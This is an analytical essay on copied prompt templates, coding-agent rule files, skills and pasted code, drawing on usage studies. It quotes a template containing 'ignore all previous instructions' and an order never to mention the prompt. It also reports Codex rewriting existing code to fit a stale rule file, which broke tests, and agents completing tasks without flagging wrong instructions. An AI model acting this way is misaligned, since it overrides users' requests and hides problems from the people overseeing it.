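The Midjourney template that WildChat's users sent so often contains instructions for a chatbot to write prompts for the image generator. Fewlogs, a prompt library, publishes a text with the same opening. The user supplies a concept, such as "a bakery at dawn". The chatbot describes its details, surroundings and mood, picks a style, and says how to achieve it, for instance with a particular camera. It ends the prompt with two settings, "--ar" for the image's proportions and "--v" for the Midjourney version.

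The template gives no reasons for its rules, so the purposes in this table are inferred.

| Line | Problem it probably solved | Does a later user share it? | Result of literal execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colons, and no use of the word "description" | The chatbot put labels such as "description:" into its prompts | Only if the chatbot still does so | Impossible, since "/imagine prompt:" and "16:9" contain colons |
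| No comma between the two settings | A comma could stop Midjourney from reading them | Yes | Working settings |
| Each prompt on a single line | Each one had to go into Midjourney as one command | Yes, if they paste by hand | Prompts that are easy to paste |
| "--v 5" for anything not in a Japanese style | Getting the newest model | Yes, but version 5 is now old | Pictures from an old model, if it still runs |
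| Four prompts for each concept | Having a choice | Sometimes | Three spare prompts for someone who wanted one |
| One prompt in a realistic photographic style | Having a photographic option | Sometimes | A photograph for someone who wanted only drawings |
| No unreal concept described as "photographic" | Confused pictures of imaginary things | Sometimes | A clash with the line above if the concept is a dragon |
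| Write in [TARGETLANGUAGE] | Serving people who use different languages | Yes | An unfilled blank, unless software fills it |
| Two examples from the video game Halo Reach | Showing the layout | They need the layout but not the game | Armour and battlefields may turn up in other pictures |

Nobody can follow the whole template literally, because its ban on colons contradicts the format it requires the chatbot to use. Both of the author's examples also break the ban. Chatbots evidently produced usable prompts anyway, so they must have been guessing which colons the author meant to ban.

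The template's author probably wrote "--v 5" between 15 March 2023, when version 5 was released, and 3 May, when Midjourney made version 5.1 the default (Willison, 2023, *Midjourney 5.1*). The default has been version 8.2 since July 2026, according to Crosley's *AI Image Generation*, and the comparison chart in Midjourney's *Version* starts at version 6. The line probably selected the best model available when it was written, but that model is now more than three years old.

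The order of the template's descriptions has lasted much better. Crosley recommends nearly the same order, starting with the subject, then adding details, context, style and technical terms, and putting the settings last. It is less clear that the descriptions should be long. Midjourney's *Prompt Basics* says that short, simple prompts usually give the best images and that long lists can confuse the process. But the same guide suggests specifying the medium, surroundings and mood if they matter to the user, and Midjourney says that version 8.1 follows detailed prompts better than its predecessor. So whether long descriptions suit a later user depends on how much control she wants over the picture.

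### The pretend Linux terminal

The "act as a Linux terminal" prompt began as an experiment. Willison (2022) reported on 5 December that Jonas Degrave had asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a Linux shell, a program that people control by typing commands. He gave it more and more complicated commands, and by the end the imaginary computer was exchanging messages with an imaginary version of ChatGPT.

The prompt was in a public collection the same day. *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts* (Akın, 2022), now called prompts.chat, put it first and described the whole collection only as prompts that work well. An early version links to Degrave's post as a reference, so users could at least find out where the text came from.

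For Degrave's purpose, nearly every line makes sense:

- The chatbot must reply only with the terminal's output, in a code block (a box that displays text as a computer would). This makes the reply look like a real terminal.
- It must not write explanations, because a talkative chatbot would spoil the illusion.
- It must not type commands unless told to. Otherwise it might carry on the session by itself.
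- The user will put plain English in curly brackets, which gives him a way to step outside the game.
- The first command is "pwd", which prints the name of the current folder and is a harmless way to start.

Telekom's *10 Useful ChatGPT Prompts For Developers* recommends the same wording for a different purpose, which is to learn and check commands, and test scripts that delete files, without risk to one's own computer. Someone learning Linux wants realistic output, as Degrave did, but also needs to know what the output means.

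Suppose she types a command that deletes a folder and its contents. A real Linux terminal normally prints nothing when this succeeds, so an assistant that follows the template exactly gives her an empty box, with no warning that the deletion would be permanent on a real machine. If she then types "what did that do?" and forgets the curly brackets, the assistant should, under the template, treat her question as a faulty command and return an error message. The pretend terminal is also a poor way to check a script, because the assistant is guessing what the computer would print.

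Other people have edited the prompt. A programmer called thisago, who was using a chatbot from the command line, changed only one rule, asking for raw plain text instead of a code block. The code-block markers would probably have shown up as stray characters in the terminal. This precise edit suggests that thisago had read the other rules and was content with them.

Playbooks' *Act as a Linux terminal* changes much more. It asks for a terminal "expert" who gives tips and advice, drops the ban on explanations, and has a blank where "pwd" used to be. This suits a learner better, but it keeps little of Degrave's prompt beyond the first few words.

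### A template for articles about films

One of the most repeated article-writing templates in WildChat mixes English and Russian. Hicke and Tomlinson counted it in 33,691 conversations. Under the template, the user will send the title of a film or television series, and the model is to check it and write a detailed text. The model must also ignore all earlier instructions and replies, write at least 1,000 characters, never mention the prompt, and answer in Russian.

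Like most of WildChat's most common templates, this one may come from a single operator's program, perhaps one that generates pages for a film website. That operator may well have wanted every instruction in it, because a minimum length stops pages from looking empty and text that never mentions the prompt can go straight onto the site.

The same lines could cause trouble for someone who copied them by hand. If she had asked earlier for no spoilers, "ignore all previous instructions" would cancel that request. The thousand-character minimum is only about 150 words of English, which is easy to write about a famous film. But if the model has only the title and year of an obscure film, the minimum makes it more likely to invent a plot. The ban on mentioning the prompt might also make it less likely to report that it can't find the film. This template's length would suit the baker's page better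 than the consultant's 2,000 words would.

### Where copied lines go wrong

The most serious failures come from lines that suppress explanations. Some version of "do not write explanations" appears in eight of the first nine prompts in the early *Awesome ChatGPT Prompts*. The line makes sense when the assistant is pretending to be a terminal. But the collection later included a virtual doctor who must give a diagnosis and treatment plan "and nothing else", and advisers on law and first aid with similar restrictions. A person with headaches and dizziness needs to know how sure the diagnosis is and which symptoms would make it an emergency, and an assistant that follows the prompt literally leaves both out.

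The line seems to have spread as template authors copied from one another. One prompt for making a chatbot imitate Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, calls for explanations when there isn't enough detail, then forbids explanations in the next sentence. The simplest explanation is that its author copied the second sentence along with the rest of the terminal prompt and never reconciled the two. If so, the prompt was already partly copied before users copied it, and even its author may not have endorsed all of it.

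Sample requests cause a different problem, because the assistant can mistake them for the user's own. The collection's prompt for translating and improving English ends with a "first sentence" in Turkish about how nice it is to be in Istanbul. If a user pastes the whole prompt and adds her own paragraph, the assistant has two texts to translate. She will easily notice if the sentence about Istanbul appears in the result. A mistake is harder to notice with the travel-guide prompt, whose sample request is from someone in Istanbul who wants to visit only museums. If a user adds "I'm in Lisbon", the assistant might drop Istanbul but still suggest only museums, and she won't know why it left out the beaches.

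The collection has since replaced some of these details with placeholders. The original pronunciation prompt was for Turkish speakers and specified Turkish spelling, but a later version has a blank for the user's mother tongue, with Turkish as the default. Software that has the user fill in the missing values first, as Raycast's extension does, should catch many of these mistakes. But a user who leaves a default unchanged is still using someone else's choice. The terminal prompt also still has "my first command is pwd" as fixed text.

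Templates can also impose a role or tone. The same translation prompt includes instructions to replace simple words with "more beautiful and elegant" ones and make the text more literary. Its author may have wanted that, but someone who chose the prompt because it also corrects spelling could end up sending their landlord a flowery complaint about a broken boiler.

Fixed lengths and formats are easier to see in the result. Playbooks' *Ultimate Midjourney prompt generator* adds "--ar 16:9" to every prompt, so a person making a phone wallpaper gets a wide picture. The limits also vary between templates for no obvious reason. Among the Midjourney templates that Fewlogs lists together, one has a limit of 100 words, another has a limit of 140, and a third includes an instruction to use as few as possible. The limit a user gets therefore depends on which template she happens to click.

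Finally, a copied line may contradict what the user typed. If she writes "just one, for a birthday card" under the Midjourney template, the instruction to produce four prompts clearly no longer applies. The conflict is harder to spot when her words only imply it. Someone who types "why did it say permission denied?" under the terminal prompt hasn't said she wants to lift the ban on explanations, but only an explanation would answer her question. Such cases are harder to resolve with the Ultimate generator, because its instructions bar the chatbot from asking for clarification. Its author was happy to request changes afterwards, which works well for someone who knows what a good result looks like.

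### The user who blamed Claude

A user may not suspect that a copied line is spoiling an assistant's answers. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the writer Gwern Branwen recalls a man who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't manage even simple copyediting or grammar suggestions on his blog posts. Branwen doubted this, looked into it, and found that the man had pasted an old ChatGPT system prompt into Claude, which made it say almost nothing.

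Branwen doesn't quote the prompt, so we can't tell which lines caused the poor answers. Perhaps Claude followed lines meant for a wordier model too closely, as the companies' advice on old prompts would suggest. This is a single anecdote, but the mistake is easy to understand, because once a system prompt is in place the user sees only the model's answers. He could have gone on believing that Claude was bad at grammar, or switched to another assistant and pasted in the same prompt.

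Old prompts may stay in place for a long time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their behaviour very little over six months. They measured behaviour such as the kinds of task people brought and the complexity of their messages, so the result is only indirect evidence about saved prompts. Still, someone who rarely changes how they use an assistant probably doesn't often reread its standing instructions.

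Branwen describes the usual way of writing system prompts as throwing in nice-sounding things "cargo-culted from other peoples' prompts" (copied in form without knowing what makes them work) and hoping for the best. He tried asking the models to write the prompts instead, then had each model write a short story to check for obvious damage. He also asked Claude to watch for any awkwardness the new system prompt might be causing. He wanted a better test, but even this crude one would probably have exposed a prompt that left Claude almost silent.

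His own published prompts would be risky to copy whole. The one for Gemini names him as the user, forbids numbered citations, puts each sentence of a finished draft on its own line, and bans yellow, brown and sepia from images. These rules suit his website and his taste. A student who pasted in the whole prompt for its sensible lines about uncertainty might not understand why each sentence of her essay was on its own line.

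### Which ingredients change the answer

Template authors also add lines meant to improve any answer, such as an expert role, a promised tip, a threat, or an order to think step by step. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested all four. Their tests included GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each model each question 25 times per prompt, because a model's answers can vary between attempts.

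In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you – but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) offered models tips of up to a trillion dollars and made threats, including one to kick a puppy. Neither tips nor threats generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy. Changing the prompt could raise or lower accuracy on individual questions by more than 30 percentage points, but it was impossible to predict which questions a change would help.

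Expert roles mostly did no better in *Playing Pretend* (2025), where Basil, Shapiro and colleagues gave six models roles that matched the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions. Only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved significantly. Telling a model that it was a layperson or a small child often made it less accurate.

The instruction to think step by step was once better justified. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), from the same group, found that the instruction raised average scores for models that didn't already reason before answering, but made their answers less consistent. Models with built-in reasoning gained little or nothing. o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 3 percent worse, and these models took 20 to 80 percent longer to answer.

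These models are all old, and current ones reason by default far more often, so the step-by-step line has probably lost even more of its value. OpenAI's gains from shorter system prompts also suggest this, but don't show which of the deleted lines were useless.

The tests measured whether answers were correct, but people include a role for other reasons too. The consultant's "write in the tone of an expert" is about how the page sounds, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure. The tests therefore don't show that the baker's favourite constraint does nothing.

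The dramatic lines in a pasted template, such as the offer of a trillion-dollar tip, are therefore mostly harmless, because the user gets much the same answer whether or not the assistant ignores them. "Do not write explanations" looks like a minor formatting rule, but following it can remove the part of the answer the user needed.

### How libraries choose and describe templates

A library could help by recording why each line is there, but the usual measures of quality reflect popularity. *prompts.chat* advertises praise from two of OpenAI's founders and over 143,000 stars on GitHub, where people use stars to bookmark or endorse a project. Those stars apply to the whole collection, so they don't measure the quality of the terminal prompt or its fourth line.

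Anyone can contribute a prompt through the website, and it then enters the collection's files automatically. The data file has fields for the title, the text, the type of prompt, whether it is meant for developers, and who contributed it, but none for the model the author used or the reason for a constraint. The link to Degrave's post in the early version was the nearest thing to an explanation, and the data file has no field for such links. According to the library, its prompts, originally written for ChatGPT, "work great with any modern AI assistant", though the case of the man with the silent Claude may be a counterexample.

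Playbooks shows how often people have viewed, copied and liked each prompt. Users view or copy a prompt before seeing any result, so the view and copy counts mostly measure the appeal of its title and description. The counts can also be tiny. Playbooks' *Midjourney prompt generator*, which starts with the same words as the template on Fewlogs, is advertised as offering "expert-crafted" prompts and has 42 views, no copies and no likes.

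Paid marketplaces such as PromptBase sell the text of a prompt, so buyers normally see only a description and sample results until they pay. That is reasonable for the seller, but a buyer can't reject a template before paying because of a line she dislikes. The samples also show results for the seller's own subjects, and the seller has every reason to pick the best ones. A buyer's rating is better evidence than a view, since she has had the chance to use the prompt. But the rating covers the whole result, and a buyer who is delighted with her picture has no reason to wonder whether it would have been better without "--v 5".

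Libraries also make it easy to use a prompt without reading it. In Raycast's extension, pressing Enter on a prompt runs it, and another command fetches one at random. More promisingly, users of prompts.chat can now propose improvements through change requests modelled on GitHub's, according to Product Hunt's *prompts.chat*. Programmers normally explain the changes they propose, so these requests could record why lines are there, if contributors write the explanations and later users can find them.

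The site also has a leaderboard for contributors. Depending on how it awards points, it could reward publishing many prompts more than repairing old ones.

### Trusting the author

Many users adopt a template because its author knows something they don't. They want the constraints because they couldn't have written them, so an assistant that discards every line the user can't explain would remove the expertise they wanted.

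Image templates are the clearest case. *The Prompt Artists* (2023) describes a template for a whimsical fantasy house with windows and doors, where the user fills in the object the house is shaped like and its location. Someone who enters "teapot" and "on a beach" didn't come up with the windows and doors. But she probably chose the template because she had seen the houses it produces, and without the rest of its wording she would get an ordinary picture of a teapot on a beach.

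Her trust has some basis, because the artists test their wording. One participant described entering a prompt, picking out the best results, and rewriting the prompt to try to repeat their quality. A line that survives this process probably helps, at least with that model and by that artist's standards. The artists also want strangers to get good results with their templates, whereas Degrave wrote his prompt to see what ChatGPT would do.

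This argument is much stronger for some copied lines than for others. A user who trusts the Midjourney template's author should want the rule about commas, even if she doesn't know what a comma would do, because the rule reflects the author's knowledge of how Midjourney parses its settings. That trust gives her no reason to want Halo Reach, which was only the author's example. If the author chose "--v 5" to get the best model available in spring 2023, relying on the author's judgement today means changing that line.

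An assistant can often work out why a template specifies a version number. This is much harder with a phrase like "more beautiful and elegant", which may have been chosen after long experiment or on a whim. The user may not be able to help either. Someone who picks the translation prompt because her English is basic has good reason to rely on another person's idea of good English, but she is also least likely to notice that her letter about the boiler is too flowery.

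## Copied rule files and skills for coding agents

A coding agent reads a project's rule file at the start of every session, so a bad line there can affect every task until somebody removes it, whereas someone who pastes a bad template into a chat can start again after one bad answer. The line can also affect people who didn't choose it. Suppose a programmer sets up a project, copies in forty rules from a template and later leaves. Her three colleagues now give the agent tasks under rules that none of them wrote. They have little reason to open the file, so a line left in it is even weaker evidence that they want it than a line left in a pasted prompt would be.

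The agent's software also presents these lines as orders. Claude Code places a note above a project's CLAUDE.md that the model "MUST follow" the file's instructions "exactly as written", as quoted in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds no such note but also delivers AGENTS.md as instructions.

Even in projects with more than one contributor, usually only one person has edited the rule file. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, collected 12,110 rule files in an older format for Cursor, an AI code editor. About 32 percent of the projects had more than one contributor, but only about 4 percent of the rule files did.

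### How much of a rule file is copied

*Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2026) studied Cursor rules in 401 open-source projects on GitHub. The sample excluded forks, which are copies of whole projects, and projects that offered only template rules, but 19,917 lines of rules (28.7 percent) were still exact duplicates. Among projects whose rules weren't complete copies of another project's, the average share of duplicated lines was 16.3 percent, and the ten highest shares were above 96 percent. Most projects seem to write most of their own rules, while a few copy nearly everything.

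Duplication was more common among instructions aimed at the model, such as a role to play or an order to ask clarifying questions, than among facts about the project. Jiang and Nam suggest that such instructions are easier to reuse across projects, or that developers copy them because they are new to writing for a model. Many of these lines do suit any project, but they are also the most likely to go out of date when the model changes.

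Identical text in two projects' rule files doesn't prove that one copied the other. Two developers who ask the same AI system for rules may get the same sentence, and some files clearly came from a chatbot. One still contained the remark "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", which suggests that nobody had read the file closely since pasting it.

Other lines came from the makers of tools. The project Papermark had copied "You MUST use @trigger.dev/sdk/v3" from the repository of Trigger.dev, a tool it uses for running background jobs. Copying the line was sensible, since the tool's makers know best how to import it. But the "v3" makes it risky, because if the makers change the import, they will presumably update their own file, while Papermark's copy will stay the same until someone notices. Another project had copied the rule "Prefer iteration and modularization over code duplication".

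*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), an October 2026 census of 22,854 popular, active projects, found much less shared text. Of these projects, 26.3 percent had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Among those that did, only 3.4 percent had instructions that shared a paragraph word for word with the instructions of at least two other owners, and 1.0 percent had a near-duplicate of another owner's whole file.

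This doesn't show that copying has declined. Zarzycki counted only paragraphs of at least 80 characters and ignored text from known generators, so a copied paragraph with one changed word could go uncounted, while Jiang and Nam would have caught it by comparing lines. Cursor users also have a well-known collection of template rules to copy from. Counting more broadly, Zarzycki found that a third of the instructions had some trace of a generator, a tool, shared text or an AI system's involvement in creating the file.

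Some of that text is useful even though nobody on the team wrote it. In 44 projects, the web framework Next.js had inserted a block warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. About 16 percent of the instructions carried the signature of a command that has an agent write the file. Such a file should fit the project better than a template, but the developers may not have considered each line.

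The studies also differ on how many rule files are edited after creation. Sun and colleagues found that 67.3 percent of their files had never changed, while Zarzycki found edits to 81.8 percent. Sun's projects were mostly small ones with few commits, and Zarzycki's all had at least 1,000 stars. Neglected rules are therefore probably most common in small projects, although edited files may contain them too, since someone who changes one line may not reread the rest.

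A developer who copies a project's whole section on commit messages (the notes that describe each saved change) for its formatting advice may also adopt a policy on crediting AI systems without noticing. Among projects with rules about commit messages, 7.5 percent forbid crediting an AI system and about half as many require it. The copied file probably won't include a reason for the policy, since 74 percent of the instructions Zarzycki examined had none.

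### Whether rule files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai built 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had supplied their own rule files. Four agents tried each task with the developers' file, with a file generated by an agent, and with no file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
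|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

The table gives success rates and average costs per task. Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2, but neither change was statistically significant. The difference of about 4 points between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Costs rose by about 19 percent with the developers' files and 23 percent with the generated ones. On another 300 tasks, from popular projects without rule files, generated files barely changed the success rate and raised costs by 20 percent.

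The extra cost arose largely because the agents followed the rule files. With a rule file, they ran more tests and read more files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The generated files mostly repeated the project's existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7 percent on average and did better than the developers' files.

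Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, got a more favourable result. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They didn't measure whether the code was correct.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no measurable difference in correctness between agents with and without context files. Claude Code passed 53 percent of its attempts without a file and 56 percent with one, while Codex passed 59 percent without and 57 percent with. But the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time.

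These results conflict less than they seem to, because a file can make an agent faster without making its code more correct. Khatri also suggests that a rule file can only change the outcome of borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and that these differ between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, six were borderline for only one of them. Khatri therefore thinks that Lulla's tests of Codex and Gloaguen's tests, which he describes as using Claude, might have measured different effects. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, and its costs rose, so the choice of agent can't fully explain the different results.

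The contents of the files probably matter more. One file in Khatri's study warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23 percent sooner. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, so the result is tentative. A file that encourages more testing would have the opposite effect. If someone copied the warning into a project whose tests take ten seconds, the agent might skip them for no good reason.

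None of these evaluations compared copied lines with lines written for the project. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Zarzycki mentions, in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds up, an agent scoring better with a rule file is poor evidence that the file's rules suit the project.

### How reliably agents follow a rule

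McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of a rule file affects whether a coding agent follows it. He gave Claude Code one easily checked rule, to start every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Over 1,650 sessions, he varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. Without the rule, the agent never wrote the comment.

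None of the four variations had a detectable effect. In the main tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent followed the rule in 60 percent of functions when the file had 25 lines and in 64 percent when it had 500. A long block of copied text may therefore do little to weaken the project's own rules. This is compatible with the finding that models almost always break at least one rule out of 80, because McMillan tracked a single rule and filled the rest of the file with ordinary project information.

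The test of contradictions is more worrying for a team with copied rules. The second file banned comments inside functions, other than documentation, but the agent still wrote the tracking comment in 64.1 percent of functions, compared with 63.7 percent without the ban. A team that cared about the ban would have seen the agent break it in most functions.

Compliance depended much more on the task, at 71 percent when the agent built a new dashboard and 45 percent when it reworked an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also tended to fall during a session, by an average of 5.6 percent with each additional function, though the pattern varied between tasks. Newer models may well comply more consistently. But if an agent follows an unwanted copied rule only some of the time, the project ends up with code in two styles, which can be harder to clean up than a consistent mistake.

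### When a rule contradicts the code

Researchers have tested what agents do when rules don't match the project, but they used outdated rules rather than copied ones. The two cases are much the same for the agent, because in both it sees an instruction that the surrounding code contradicts.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file required one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

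In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents followed a written standard over contradicting code on every contested decision in 39 trials. They did so even when the experimenters swapped the two practices so that the standard required the worse one, so a preference for the convention in the file doesn't explain the result. Xu and Wu attribute it to the model receiving the code only as tool output, which has less authority than an instruction.

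Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own rule file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. However, in all of their projects the code was right and the file was wrong.

In real projects it can be the other way round. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compared architectural rules with the code they governed and found that most of the broken rules had been broken before anyone wrote them down. Such rules often state what the team is aiming for. An agent that always follows the code over the rules would add more of what the team wants to remove.

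Bad rules can survive because agents work around them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents ran an outdated test command almost every time and followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. In 130 of the 133 runs that took an outdated path, the agent found the right location anyway, usually by searching, and finished without correcting the instruction file. The developer sees a completed task and has no reason to suspect the rule, so the next agent makes the same mistake.

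### Checking a rule against its project

In an invented example, a freelancer building an online shop for a bakery copies 60 lines of rules published by a payments company into a coding agent's instructions. One of them is "Store every price as a whole number of cents." This rule was right for the company because its payment service accepted only whole cents and its database stored every amount that way. The bakery's shop stores prices in euros, using a number type that handles decimals exactly, so it doesn't have the rounding errors that the rule prevents.

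The baker now asks the agent to add a 10 percent discount on yesterday's bread, so a €4.50 loaf should cost €4.05. If the agent follows the rule, it writes 405 into the price column, and the rest of the shop's code charges €405.

Before writing anything, the agent could look for evidence in three places:

| Where it looks | What it finds in the bakery's shop | What would suggest a planned move to cents |
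|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Every page, test and database column uses euros | Recent code uses cents and older code uses euros |
| Dependencies (the outside software the project uses) | The payment library takes amounts in euros | The project has just switched to a library that takes cents |
| History of the rule file | All 60 lines arrived in one change, and nobody has edited them | Someone added this line by itself, with a note about moving to cents |

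Together, the three findings make it very likely that the line came from elsewhere and doesn't describe anything the baker or the freelancer wants. The code alone wouldn't show this, since the freelancer might have written the rule as a goal. The history alone wouldn't either, because people also add their own rules in bulk. In this case the agent should use euros even if a move to cents is planned, because a single price in cents would break the shop until the rest had changed. It can mention the rule in its reply so that the freelancer can correct or remove it.

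Models may already take more care over how code handles money than over most other coding conventions. Claude Code followed Xu and Wu's outdated files less than half the time for only two of 16 kinds of choice, and one of those was prices. But in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, the agents calculated money with imprecise floating-point numbers when the written standard required it.

Many rules leave no trace in the code. Xu and Wu distinguish a rule for the agent, such as running the tests before saving a change, from a description of the code phrased as a command. An agent can check the description by reading the code but can't check the rule that way, so it shouldn't drop such a rule merely because the code contains no evidence for it. Other records sometimes help. For example, if a copied rule requires a certain format for commit messages, the agent can see whether the team's previous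 messages use it.

The check is also much weaker in a new project. If the freelancer had copied the rules before writing any code, the agent would have built the whole shop in cents, and every later check would find that the code matched the rule. That match would show only that an agent had followed the rule, not that anyone had wanted it. The agent would still have a good reason to keep using cents, because the shop would now depend on them.

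### Skills from public registries

A skill is meant for reuse, so a user who installs one from a public registry is copying on purpose, but she may have read only its name and description. The agent decides when to load it, so she may not know when its instructions are affecting an answer.

Registries are enormous. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, which collects public skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June 2026. Estimates of how many are copies vary widely with the method:

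- Of the 1.43 million skill files that *Skills Are Not Islands* examined, 0.52 percent were identical to another file, character for character.
- *Agent Skills* (2026) found that 46.3 percent of the listings in a marketplace shared a name with at least one other, ignoring capitals and special characters.
- *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) started with 5,410 popular skills from the marketplace skills.sh and had 4,061 left after removing repeated names.
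- *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) collected 775,790 skills from four marketplaces and reports 29,416 after a step that removed repeated identifiers, although other filtering may account for part of the drop.

The first figure almost certainly understates copying because it leaves out edited copies. The figures based on names are probably too high, since different people could each write their own skill and call it "code-review". *SkillCenter* (2026) compared the texts and found 45 exact duplicates and 51 pairs of near-duplicates on the marketplace ClawHub. One pair of identical skills had different names, "agent-community-news" and "agent-discussion", so a search for repeated names would have missed it. No study appears to have measured how often users edit a skill after installing it, or whether they read it.

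A copied skill can go wrong in the same ways as a copied rule. In one skill file, the software company Supabase told agents that its dashboard used version 18 of React, a library for building web pages, and that they should skip features of version 19. According to Xu and Wu, this text stayed in the file for 13 days after the dashboard had moved to version 19. Supabase then corrected it, but anyone who had already copied the file would still have the old text. In a project that had used version 19 from the start, the line about version 18 would never have been true. Anthropic also warns that skills written for older models can be too prescriptive. This is harder to fix in copies, because the author can revise only the original.

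Skills have one advantage over a paragraph pasted from a blog, which is that SkillsMP links each listing to its source on GitHub, so an agent could compare an installed skill with the current original. If the two differ, the author may have corrected something or the user may have changed a line on purpose, and the project's history would often show which. But *Skills Are Not Islands* reports that about one in eight of the listed skills couldn't be retrieved, for reasons including dead links and projects that had become private.

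## Pasted code and the choices its first author made

Code contains more unexplained choices than a prompt of the same length, because a program can't be vague. The marketing consultant could have asked for "a fairly long article", but a programmer who wants a request to time out has to write a number of seconds. She may have measured how long the server takes, or just typed 30 because it looked reasonable. An exact value in code can therefore be weak evidence of what its source author wanted, and even weaker evidence of what someone who pastes it wants.

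### What a snippet settles

Code can also be right in one program and wrong in another. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who looks up how to combine two status values and finds code that adds them. Her program stores statuses as flags, which she has to merge with a bitwise OR instead. Both operators turn 1 and 2 into 3, so a quick test might not reveal the mistake. But adding 1 and 1 gives 2, while the OR gives 1.

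Most of the choices in a snippet can be either incidental details or requirements, as these invented cases show:

| What the snippet fixes | Why its author may have chosen it | When the user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| An old library version | It was the newest at the time | The rest of her project uses it |
| A limit of 100 rows | It kept the example's output short | The service refuses larger requests |
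| Code that ignores errors | Handling them would have distracted from the point | One faulty order mustn't stop the others |
| A field called "cust_ref" | It matched the author's database | Another program looks for that name |
| A file path | It was the author's own folder | A nightly backup collects the file from there |
| A disabled security check | The author was using a test server | Rarely, and only on a private system |

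Omissions can mislead too. Forum answers are often short illustrations, so the author may have left out error handling only to save space.

### What programmers copied from Stack Overflow

Programmers copied code long before they had AI assistants, and several studies have examined copying from Stack Overflow. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) surveyed 122 active users in 2015. Of these, 79 percent had copied or adapted a snippet within the past month, and 49 percent had given no reference to the source the last time they did so. From Java code on GitHub, Baltes and Diehl estimated that at most a quarter of copied snippets had the attribution that the site's licence requires. Without a link to the source, a programmer can't easily check whether someone has since corrected the answer, and an assistant that later works on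 the code can't easily find out what the snippet was originally for.

Some of the code had already been copied from elsewhere when it reached the forum. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (*Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, 2018) compared 72,365 Java snippets with 111 open-source projects and found strong evidence that 153 snippets came from a particular project. The projects had since changed their code for 100 of these, and 10 of the outdated snippets were buggy. One came from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. Hadoop's developers rewrote the code in 2013 to fix a fault that could appear when several parts of a program ran at once, but the forum answer, posted in 2009, still had the old version in 2017.

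Of 131 experienced answerers who had been told that code in their answers was outdated, 26 said they rarely or never fixed it. Most of the outdated snippets weren't buggy, though, so age alone is a poor reason for an assistant to rewrite code.

Security settings were a more serious problem. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues, 2017) reports that 15.4 percent of 1.3 million Android apps contained security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, and that 97.9 percent of those apps had at least one insecure snippet.

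One snippet accounts for most of this, appearing in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. It makes an app accept any digital certificate as proof of a server's identity, so an attacker can impersonate the server. Nearly all the apps with insecure connection code matched a snippet that someone had posted in a question, so its author may have been asking for help with it. Fischer and colleagues couldn't prove that every match came from Stack Overflow, though they thought it very likely.

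Commenters had warned against that snippet. In general, insecure snippets with warnings ended up in more apps than those without, perhaps because people both copy popular code more and comment on it more. The developers who copied that snippet presumably wanted the connection to work, and the snippet made the error message go away. Few of them can have wanted their apps to trust impostors.

### The byte-counting snippet

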